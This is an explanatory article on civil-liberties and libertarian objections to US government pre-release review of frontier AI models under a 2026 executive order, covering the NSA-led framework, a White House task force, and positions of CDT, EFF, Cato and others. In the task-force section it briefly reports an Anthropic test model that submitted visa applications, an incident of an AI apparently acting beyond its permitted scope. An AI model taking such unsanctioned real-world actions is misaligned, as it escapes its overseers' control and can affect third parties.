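# Civil-liberties and libertarian objections to government review of AI models

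## How the US government reviews AI models before release

Pre-release review is government examination of an AI model before its developer releases it to partners or the public. The current US programme is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers of unusually capable models, which the industry calls "frontier models", can give federal agencies access to them for up to 30 days before other organisations get it. Participation is voluntary, and the stated purpose is to defend against computer attacks.

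Civil-liberties groups and libertarian think tanks worry that officials who can delay a product could use that power to punish the company behind it, whether over a political quarrel or for no good reason. The fewer written rules the officials work under, the harder this is to prove. How well the worry fits this programme depends on its details, some of which are secret.

### From Mythos to the June order

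On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, but did not release it to the general public. It instead launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort with eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, to secure critical software (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says the model has found thousands of vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model can also work out how to exploit them, which shortens the time an attacker needs. The same skill is useful to a hospital's security team and to a ransomware gang, and whichever gets the model first has an advantage. Anthropic had decided by itself who would get access first, but the White House soon wanted a say in such decisions.

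On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful models. Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for the testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

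Before the new policy, the US government had tried both mandatory reporting and voluntary testing. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report safety-test results for models trained above a set amount of computing power. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, contrasts that reversal with the new policy. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the Biden order nor those agreements gave the government a say in who would get a model first.

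The day after the CAISI announcement, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a possible measure that was much stronger. He told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order under which developers would release new models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Taken literally, this is mandatory vetting. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and the company bears the burden of proof. Hassett added that the order, or whatever other tool the White House chose, would probably apply to Mythos first, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

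The text that reached Trump later that month was milder. An early draft called on developers to give the government their models up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE. Trump called off the signing on 21 May out of concern that such a policy could weaken America's lead in AI, the Associated Press wrote in Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May, and Trump signed the order on 2 June, with the window now at 30 days. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to the leaked one. Any retreat from Hassett's drug-style approval had therefore mostly happened before Trump called off the signing, and the shorter window is the only change outsiders can identify with confidence.

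### What the order provides

The three-page order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mostly concerns ordinary cyber defence: securing federal networks, hiring specialists, and forming a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 3, which covers review, gave a group of departments 60 days to develop a benchmark (a standard set of tests that yields a score) and a "voluntary framework" for dealing with developers.

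| Office | Part in the review under section 3 |
|---|---|
| Treasury; Department of War (the Pentagon), through the National Security Agency (NSA); Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA | Build the benchmark and design the framework |
| Director of the NSA | Determines the threshold for a "covered" model |
| National Cyber Director; the president's science and technology assistant | Advise on the design and on the threshold |
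| Director of CISA | Helps with the design and advises on the threshold |
| Department of Commerce, through NIST | Advises on the design |

The NSA, the government's electronic-intelligence agency, has the central role. The benchmark is classified, and agencies share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Commerce is one of the departments that advise on the design, but the NSA director is not required to consult it about the threshold. The order does not name CAISI, the body that has testing agreements. This arrangement is unfavorable to critics who would prefer a civilian technical reviewer, though nothing in section 3 stops the other agencies from using CAISI's work.

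A model counts as a "covered frontier model" based on its score on "advanced cyber capabilities". Under the order's terms, a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, nor would a model that was objectionable only for its politics. The wording is slightly ambiguous about who applies the test. Read strictly, the NSA director sets the threshold, and a separate clause has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether their model crosses it. Presumably the NSA director's office also answers those requests.

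A developer asks the government whether the designation applies to a model still in development. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government "collaborate" to select these partners before they receive the model. Trusted partners are organisations allowed to use a reviewed model before the public, so that defenders such as utilities and banks can find and fix their weaknesses first. The order sets conditions on the government's access, covering confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property.

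The 30 days cover only the government's access to the model. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that general release usually follows the partner phase, so the delay to the open market can exceed 30 days. The order does not limit how long partners may have a model to themselves. It also contains no criteria for choosing partners, as a commentary on the legal site Mondaq observes, although early access to such a model is valuable both to the organisations that receive it and to the company that sells it.

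The order has no test that a model could fail. A high score on its capability benchmark brings a model into the programme, but no score keeps a model off the market. Section 3 does not specify what reviewers should look for once they have access, whether they must report their findings to the developer, or what happens if they find something alarming on day 29. It sets no penalty for a company that declines to take part and no procedure for disputing a finding. A clause near the end states that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a company that felt mistreated would have to sue under another law or the Constitution.

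The lack of a rule for models that fail review makes sense if the programme is truly voluntary, since a company may release its model whatever the reviewers think. But it also leaves officials who find something alarming with no agreed response. Another of the closing clauses preserves every power that agencies already hold under existing law. Those powers are considerable; within weeks the Commerce Department had used export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

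The administration answers these objections with section 3(c) of the order, which states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, relied on that clause the day the order came out. He told those who feared an "FDA for AI" that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme, as the conservative site NewsBusters reported in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The text would contradict an agency that claimed the order as its legal basis for a licence. But "forbids" overstates the clause's effect, because it only withholds a power under this one section. It does not bar an agency from demanding approval under a different statute or from pressing a company informally. Fenwick adds that companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate, since the federal government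 is an important customer for many of them.

### The August framework

The order's 60-day deadline fell on 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Two days later, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline but declined to reveal what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and policymakers had expected to read the framework. The official's position was that an unclassified document is not necessarily public.

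Outsiders know about the review from people who attended, or heard about, a staff-level meeting with companies at the White House on 4 August. Their accounts, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), give some practical details. Agencies are to keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them, and log who does. Several administration officials share the review, and no single office is in charge. The government encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the finished product. This makes sense for testing because an early version may behave quite differently from the one on sale, but it also means that any objection will come close to the launch date, when delay costs the most.

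The framework also seems to define a covered model differently from the order. The sources told Axios that the term now covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, with no clear definition of either phrase. "Closed" excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. "National-security risks" could cover much more than a hacking benchmark measures, and the phrase leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

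The framework's status was uncertain for a while. Representatives of more than ten companies attended the August meeting and discussed, among other things, whether they needed another meeting to settle details, 高 writes. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and its secrecy has since led to a lawsuit.

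### The task force under Jay Clayton

The White House added a second layer in the autumn. At the end of September Trump hosted AI executives and announced a voluntary accord that would in effect let their companies police themselves. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on AI. Trump, who has tried to rename AI "super intelligence", calls it the "Super Intelligence Force". Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press report *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton...* (ABC News, 2026).

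The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three areas: "model control and accountability", biosecurity along with other dual-use technology, and the protection of computer systems and critical infrastructure. The report will therefore cover biological risk, which the June order left out of its definition of a covered model.

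No new laws or rules came up at that meeting, but the task force's leaders did not make cooperation sound entirely voluntary. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they warned companies they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or a failure to take responsibility for them. The first incident before them involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Ferguson's role raises the question of punishment, because his commission can bring enforcement cases against companies, and he now helps to lead a body that asks the same companies to report their own failures.

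In the most recent change, on 3 December, the White House published dates for the accord's commitments. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by 31 December they would hire outside auditors, form internal teams to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls and, if possible, hold a meeting of an independent board committee to check compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They do not cover the government's own 30-day review, which is still based on the June order and the unpublished framework.

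### Supporters and critics

Both parties have members who support some kind of early government access to AI models. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for US intelligence agencies not to have it. An essay in Tech Policy Press quotes him and disagrees. It argues that when the NSA secretly evaluates a model before it goes on sale, one country's intelligence services have absorbed the model before anyone else could examine it, and the model has not passed a safety review.

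Most other critics dispute that review is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, argues that no single step by the administration created a licensing regime, but that together the steps amount to de facto licensing, in which a company needs government permission in practice although no law requires it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly says that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. The newsletter Transformer treats the point as nearly settled. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) remarks in passing that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise current practice.

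Libertarians object to government pre-approval more generally. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called the framework a "black-boxed" evaluation whose criteria and reasoning the public will never see. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit that defends civil liberties online, warns that officials could use such a programme to punish companies for political or arbitrary reasons.

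## What the Center for Democracy & Technology and other civil-liberties groups accept and fear

CDT's warning about punishment came in a statement that mostly welcomed the June order. Samir Jain, CDT's vice president of policy, emailed the statement to reporters on the day Trump signed the order. Jain wrote that advanced models threaten "the integrity of the companies and critical infrastructure on which we all rely" and that the order takes steps against that threat. Thompson (2026), in *June EO a ‘Continuation’ of White House Approach to AI, Lawyer Says*, also quotes him calling the testing and benchmarking programmes important for cybersecurity and for "other risks". CIO Dive, a trade publication for corporate technology managers, reports that he praised the order's push for more resources for state and local officials.

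CIO Dive paraphrased Jain as saying that the order avoids a mandatory licensing process. His wording, as Thompson quotes it, is more cautious. It says the order "attempts to avoid the deeply concerning implications of a mandatory licensing regime", which leaves open whether it succeeds.

Jain added the condition that the order should not become a way for the administration to "punish companies for political or other arbitrary reasons", and said CDT would watch how agencies carried it out. Jain said this ten days before the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, so it is not a comment on that episode, but it does concern the administration now in office. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, raised a similar worry about future administrations on the same occasion. It praised Trump's "light-touch" approach but feared that a later administration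 would misuse the order's vague powers.

Jain's phrase covers two different wrongs. Political punishment requires a motive, as when officials delay a model because its maker criticised them. An arbitrary decision may have no motive, but no consistent rule explains it, as when officials hold one company's model for 30 days and clear a rival's with the same score without delay. Arbitrariness should be easier to prove, since outsiders can compare two decisions without knowing what anyone intended, provided they can see the decisions and the rule.

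### What Jain had asked for in May

In a May interview with CIO Dive, Jain had said he hoped that the review process would be as voluntary as possible and that clear standards would govern it. He also wanted to know what would happen when a test turned up something bad.

Voluntary review protects a company because it can withdraw if the reviewer treats it unfairly. The words "as possible" imply that voluntariness is a matter of degree. Lawyers at the firm Morrison Foerster, whom Thompson quotes, wrote that early engagement may have practical advantages for developers, such as building credibility with the government. If those advantages are large enough, a developer has little real choice. Lydia Clougherty Jones, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO Dive that nothing stops the government from influencing a release by other means, such as the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law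 that gives the president powers over private industry.

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order created the framework for a workable regulatory regime but failed to make it mandatory. One reason to agree is that a voluntary review reaches only the developers who accept it, and the most careless developer has the most reason to refuse. CDT's preference for voluntary review therefore sacrifices some security. Its case rests on the judgement that giving officials a veto is the greater danger, at least under the current rules.

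Without clear standards, a company whose launch is held up for three weeks on national security grounds cannot tell whether the reviewer has an honest concern or a grudge. Published criteria would let the company and a court check the decision, and would protect a conscientious official from false accusations of bias. Agencies ordinarily make binding rules by publishing a proposal, taking comments and giving reasons that a judge can examine. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass that process.

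Jain has not got what he asked for on this point. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still listed which models the framework covers, and who may read it, among the things outsiders did not know. Erin Prest, a cybersecurity lawyer at McCarter & English, raised with Thompson the smaller question of how much the government will tell a developer about why its model is or is not covered. There is a decent reason to keep the test items secret, since a published hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. That reason does not apply to the procedure, the deadlines or the grounds for an objection.

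Jain's most specific point was a question about what would follow bad results. "Was the government going to try to block the release of the model", he asked, or would it insist that the developer reduce the risk? A company told to reduce the risk can still release the model once it has done so, and any dispute is about engineering, whereas a company whose release is blocked can only sue or lobby. Officials can also block a model without saying so, by never accepting a fix as good enough.

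The signed order did not close the gap he had identified. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, examined it two weeks later in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), which describes how a review could end in deadlock. Government testers and developers may disagree about how severe a weakness is or how to repair it, and even agreed repairs take time, while the window closes after 30 days. It seems the developer can then release the model anyway, but developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they do. On this account, officials need no formal veto, because a company that cannot predict the consequences of a release may decide to wait.

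### CDT's record on testing

CDT's earlier work is more open to regulation than its June statement alone might suggest. In a January report on AI auditing, CDT (2025) wrote that assessing a system against defined standards can be highly effective in leading to action. Its examples include voluntary fixes, required repairs and "gating market access", meaning that a product must pass before it can go on sale, which is close to what a licence does. Listing that option is not the same as recommending it for frontier models, but CDT plainly does not object to every test that has consequences. Jain repeated CDT's condition of "defined standards" in 2026.

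The auditing report also ranks assessments by independence. A company's review of itself ranks low, and verification by a credible outsider who is "reasonably disinterested" in the result ranks higher. A federal agency is independent of the developer, but it may well have an interest in the outcome, because the government is also a large customer for AI and, in Anthropic's case, the company's opponent in court. CDT's scale measures independence from the developer, not the independence from politics that Jain's warning is about.

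CDT has also argued for giving evaluators more access. In April comments on a draft report about frontier models, written for California, CDT (2025) cited research that "black-box" access, which only lets an auditor send a model inputs and read its outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. The research held that independent evaluators also need information about how developers trained and deployed the system. The comments also cited a CDT article that called Colorado's AI Act a step in the right direction. That act is binding, so CDT's concern about licensing new models does not come from a general dislike of legal duties for AI companies.

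CDT has become more cautious about what tests can prove. Its September explainer, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), says outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a developer lacks, but it also calls effective assessment an open technical problem. Evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, nobody can fully foresee how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. A government reviewer would face the same problems. When measurements are weak, the verdict depends more on the reviewer's judgement, which is harder for anyone else to check.

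A companion piece, CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. CDT thus worries that a review could fail the public by granting an approval that means little, as well as treat developers unfairly.

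### Briefs, letters and signatures

Before Jain warned of punishment, CDT had already told a court that the government was punishing an AI company. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a company's products endanger government systems, which shuts it out of some federal work. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and CDT asked to file a brief supporting the company's request for preliminary relief (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). The ACLU said the brief was an effort to stop the government from "punishing Anthropic" for its advocacy on AI guardrails.

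The brief and Jain's statement both represent CDT's position as an organisation. Signatures by its staff are weaker evidence of it. Alexandra Givens, its chief executive, signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic. Her co-signatories included a former CIA director and two former secretaries of the Navy, according to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026). Her signature is consistent with what CDT argued in court. Kevin Bankston, a CDT staff member, signed the June open letter on the export controls in a personal capacity, so his signature does not establish CDT's position on them.

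The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, also entered the debate through the Pentagon dispute. It joined a brief supporting Anthropic with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the libertarian Cato Institute, and others. EFF summarised the argument as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning that the government had punished a company for protected speech. The ACLU's and FIRE's briefs concern a sanction the Pentagon imposed after a public quarrel. They are good evidence that both groups would oppose a review used for retaliation, but give almost no indication of what either thinks about testing models before release.

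### Where the groups disagree

EFF, the Brennan Center and Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over abuses of government power, have also addressed federal control of new models. Like CDT, they distrust the discretion this administration has claimed. They disagree about how dangerous the models are and whether the government should ever be able to stop one.

EFF is the most sceptical about the danger. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) calls the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. It objects mainly to the export controls, which limit the supply of a technology to foreigners. EFF argues that the ability to find software flaws is hardly new for a language model, that competitors are closing whatever gap exists, and that Mythos isn't dangerous enough to justify such exceptional treatment.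 Jain, by contrast, called the cyber threats "real and growing".

EFF says other models with similar hacking skills remain free of export controls. If so, danger alone cannot explain why the government singled out Anthropic's models, however dangerous they are. EFF's claim that competitors are catching up is weaker support for its case, because it could equally justify stricter treatment for all of them. EFF accepts that real cyber risks "may ultimately justify limited regulations", provided the rules are "rational and evenhanded" and no more burdensome than public safety requires. It leaves open whether the controls were a punishment or a misguided security measure.

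EFF has another reason for caution, which Jain's statement doesn't include. It has argued since its fights over encryption in the 1990s that code is speech, so a limit on publishing software restricts expression as well as trade. Its tone is milder towards the 30-day review, which it calls voluntary and light-touch. It complains that one company got export controls while the others got this review.

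The Brennan Center goes furthest towards binding control. It says the government will have to keep "leverage to slow or halt" releases when the country's defences need time to catch up. It also notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority for testing and "potentially licensing" advanced models. Jain, by contrast, called mandatory licensing "deeply concerning". A statute and an independent agency would answer much of the complaint about arbitrary decisions, but under a licensing system a company still could not release its product until an official agreed.

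The Brennan Center worries that the present agencies may not be able to do the work. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. It has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House wants to cut its budget by a further $700 million. The NSA kept most of its money but lost leaders in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge. The Treasury knows bank security but lacks the expertise to lead on AI. Procedural safeguards against political revenge would not stop an understaffed reviewer from producing arbitrary results by misreading a test or running out of time.

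The Brennan Center also points out that officials can use discretion to do favours. Sacks left his White House post in March, but according to media reports he persuaded Trump to hold back the order in May. He dropped his opposition once the White House shortened the review window. Some developers have made large donations to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions. These events show that a company with access to the president has a way around the reviewers, which puts companies without access at a disadvantage even if nobody sets out to punish them. They don't prove that a donation bought lenient treatment.

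Protect Democracy agrees that frontier models need rigorous testing. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) objects that the administration keeps the framework secret and that no legislation or other legal authority supports it. The group has sued to end the secrecy. It also writes that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get them. That claim goes further than the text of the order, which contains no approval step. The objection about legal authority is strongest if companies cannot refuse in practice, because an agency arguably needs no special statute to examine a model that a developer freely offers, but would need one to forbid a release.

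## The libertarian case against government pre-approval

Libertarians and like-minded free-market groups object to the government having the power to review AI models at all, while most civil-liberties groups object to how this administration uses it. Libertarians argue that an agency that decides when a product may go on sale controls part of its maker's income and can demand something in return for permission. Large companies can afford the approval process, but newcomers can't. Officials are blamed for harms they let through but not for benefits they delay, so they become too cautious. Libertarians also argue that a power granted to address one danger will be extended to others.

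Many of these critics wrote in May 2026 against Hassett's drug-style approval. Their argument applies to the June order only to the extent that companies cannot really refuse the review. Some steps in the argument are stronger than others.

### What a gatekeeper can demand

On 9 May the Cato Institute published an article that called pre-approval a potential "kill switch" over speech and innovation. ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026), a summary of that article, lists Cato's fears as censorship, political use of government power, and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Cato also attributed the proposal partly to a wish to retaliate against companies with dissenting views, citing the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, but the danger from Mythos would explain the proposal without that motive.

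Pre-approval gives officials leverage over AI companies, whatever the officials' motives. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, Turner Loesel (2026) of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that officials could ask for concessions because only their approval would stand between a company and the revenue from its new model. Loesel imagines that they might begin by asking for proof that the model won't help anyone build a cyber weapon, and that a later administration might tell the company to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X".

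A company's older models keep earning while officials study the next one, so the reviewer never controls all of the company's revenue, but the share it does control is still considerable. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* puts the life of a typical AI model at 10 to 15 months. On that figure, a 30-day hold uses up roughly 7 to 10 per cent of a model's time on the market, and the 90 days in the early draft of the order would have used up 20 to 30 per cent.

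Libertarians cite the Food and Drug Administration as evidence that officials abuse such power. The Cato Institute (2025) reports that after the FDA approved a second generic version of the abortion pill mifepristone in the autumn of 2025, anti-abortion politicians protested, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered a safety review of the drug, which the agency had first approved in 2000. Cato also cites the emergency contraceptive Plan B, which was sold on open shelves only after 14 years and a court order.

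These cases also show that a statute can limit political influence over approvals. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had to approve the generic because the law requires approval of a copy identical to the original. That standard held even though politicians disliked the result, but political pressure later led to a reopened review. A court eventually overruled the officials on Plan B, but a remedy that takes 14 years comes too late for a product that lasts about a year.

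A closer parallel to Loesel's concessions is the FDA's recent use of vouchers for faster review. According to the Washington Examiner's *The FDA's 'fool's gold' standard*, the White House allegedly offered quick reviews to drug makers, including Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, if they promised to cut their prices. If the allegation is true, officials could bargain with review time alone, without threatening to reject any drug. The June order gives reviewers time but no power to reject, so this is the form of bargaining that could most easily occur under it. Cheaper drugs are also popular, which fits Loesel's warning that the first concessions may well serve the public.

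Political pressure can also make a regulator too lenient. *Executive Capture of Agency Decisionmaking* (2022), a law-review article on White House interference at the FDA, describes several cases from the pandemic, including hydroxychloroquine and vaccines, in which the White House wanted faster authorisation. It proposes a scientific integrity office, oversight by Congress and the courts, and an FDA independent of the president. Its history of interference is much like Cato's, but it concludes that the FDA needs protection from politicians, while Cato wants to end the agency's monopoly on drug approval.

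### Who can afford to wait

Developers pay for a review before the model brings in any revenue. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb such costs much more easily than a startup can. He recalls that economists were less surprised than most people when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. One economist, Harold Demsetz, had quipped that "the inconvenience of competition" often led utilities to seek regulation.

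The size of this barrier depends on how the law is written. One proposal for mandatory requirements, which Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters in May, would apply only to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. A university laboratory or a small startup would be exempt. The objection still applies, because a challenger would face the full cost just as it grew large enough to threaten the leaders. The June order has no size threshold, so it would cover even a tiny company with a sufficiently capable model.

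So far the biggest companies have had the most visible delays. In the programme's first weeks, the government held up models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is some evidence against the theory that review protects incumbents, though it fits the theory that review gives officials leverage over them.

The government could also show favouritism in choosing its trusted partners. Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, credited the administration with rejecting formal licensing but warned against arrangements that "privilege selected firms". In CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, he worries that cooperation on cybersecurity will become industrial policy, in which the state steers business towards its own goals. He argues that the government is not neutral, because it also funds AI, buys it and uses it for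 war. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research centre, likewise told reporters that the review could become a gatekeeping regime that favours incumbents, according to ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). Because no criteria for choosing partners have been published, outsiders cannot check whether either concern is justified.

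### Blame and delay

Officials face hearings and headlines when they approve a harmful product, but when they delay a useful one, the people it would have helped rarely find out. This asymmetry is the main argument of Out of Control, the newsletter of Neil Chilson, who runs AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-innovation non-profit. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe had it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The newsletter cites expert estimates that delays to beta blockers led to thousands of deaths a year. It argues that delaying an AI model could do even more damage, because it would slow progress across the whole economy.

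Some of the supporting figures are weaker than the argument. The newsletter compares the 10 to 15 months that a model lasts with the 10 to 15 years that a drug needs, but the second figure runs from discovery to registration, including years of laboratory work and trials. Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, wrote in *The Milbank Quarterly* at the start of Trump's first term that the agency reviewed drugs faster and more thoroughly than any other regulator. The FDA had just approved a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy about three months after the application. Ross Marchand, director of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market advocacy group, notes in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, four fewer than the year before, while more experimental drugs were in testing. But drugs in testing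 are not yet waiting for an FDA decision, and many never reach that stage.

The asymmetry is probably smaller for AI than for medicine. A company with a finished model has several lobbyists, while a patient who might have benefited from an unapproved drug has none. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how a few last-minute calls in May stopped the signing of an order that disclaimed any mandatory authority. Delay has vocal opponents in the AI industry, at least when the delayed company has friends in the White House. But the users who would have gained from the model are still as invisible as the patients.

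### How a power spreads

Loesel uses China as an example of how a government power can spread. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it added security assessments for public-facing generative AI. Over time, regulators turned registration into licensing by withholding approval until a model reflected what the state calls "core socialist values". The example shows that this can happen, but it is little evidence of how likely the United States is to do the same, because China's government censored the internet long before it registered algorithms, and its courts do not strike down what it does.

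American evidence is thinner and more recent. The June order dealt with hacking. By August the framework reportedly covered "national-security risks" in general, and in October the task force under Clayton added biosecurity to its studies. The scope has widened within months, though every addition so far concerns physical or digital danger, not a model's politics. Jessica Melugin, Crews's colleague, said the order "leaves plenty of room for future regulatory overreach", which is fair given how few terms it defines.

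Governments can also expand powers that have nothing to do with review. According to Cato's Juan Londoño, nobody in the industry had reason before June to expect the government to use export controls to pull a commercial model from the market. The government did so by applying an old statute in a new way, and needed no new licensing power.

### Londoño's argument that informal review is worse

Londoño opposed an "FDA for AI" all spring. In July, after the government had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline and then let it return, he argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) that the White House process was worse. He still calls FDA-style approval "deeply flawed", but says it has several protections that the White House process lacks.

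A statute defines what an agency may do. The agency must tie its decision to specific risks and technical grounds, publish its reasoning, and let companies and scientists criticise or appeal it. Congress can question the officials. These requirements make it harder for officials to be unfair, though not impossible, because a bad reason is easier to attack when it is written down than when it is given over the phone. In the Fable case, Londoño writes, the government relied on verbal evidence of a flaw that another company had reported, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the restrictions lifted. He calls such a process "obscure, untraceable, and essentially undisputable".

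He overstates both sides of the comparison. Contrary to his claim, a formal process does not "guarantee" due process, and he complains in the same article that the FDA can impose extra reviews for political reasons. Companies can also challenge the informal system, as Anthropic has by taking the Pentagon to court. A milder version of his comparison holds, which is that a company regulated under a statute has a record to challenge and a standard to challenge it by.

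The Fable case doesn't support Londoño's further conclusion that companies which refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. By Anthropic's account, which he cites, the company had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. The case is arguably more worrying for developers than his conclusion suggests, because taking part in the review did not protect Anthropic from another arm of the same government.

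### No statute, or a better one

The critics were united against Hassett's plan, but Londoño's argument shows that they disagree about whether Congress should write the rules. Few of them oppose government testing itself. Chilson's newsletter accepts voluntary tests and early access for cyber defenders, and Loesel wants CAISI to keep examining models by agreement. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026), written for the Center for Data Innovation, which is pro-innovation but not libertarian, supports giving CAISI more money.

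People who want to keep government out fear that any statute will create an office that later abuses it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued this. In R Street Institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI*, he says that America had no "Federal Internet Agency" for the digital revolution and needs no "Department of AI" now. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacks a September bill in Congress for what it calls some of the most radical interventions in American legislative history.

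Yet Thierer also told a House subcommittee at the 2025 hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that Congress needed to "act promptly". The two positions are compatible if the law he wants mainly restrains regulators. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance holds a similar view. David McGarry, its research director, welcomed the lack of an approval process in the June order but questioned "just how 'voluntary'" the review would be. In the group's *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026), he says Congress has been absent and asks for a single framework that favours innovation.

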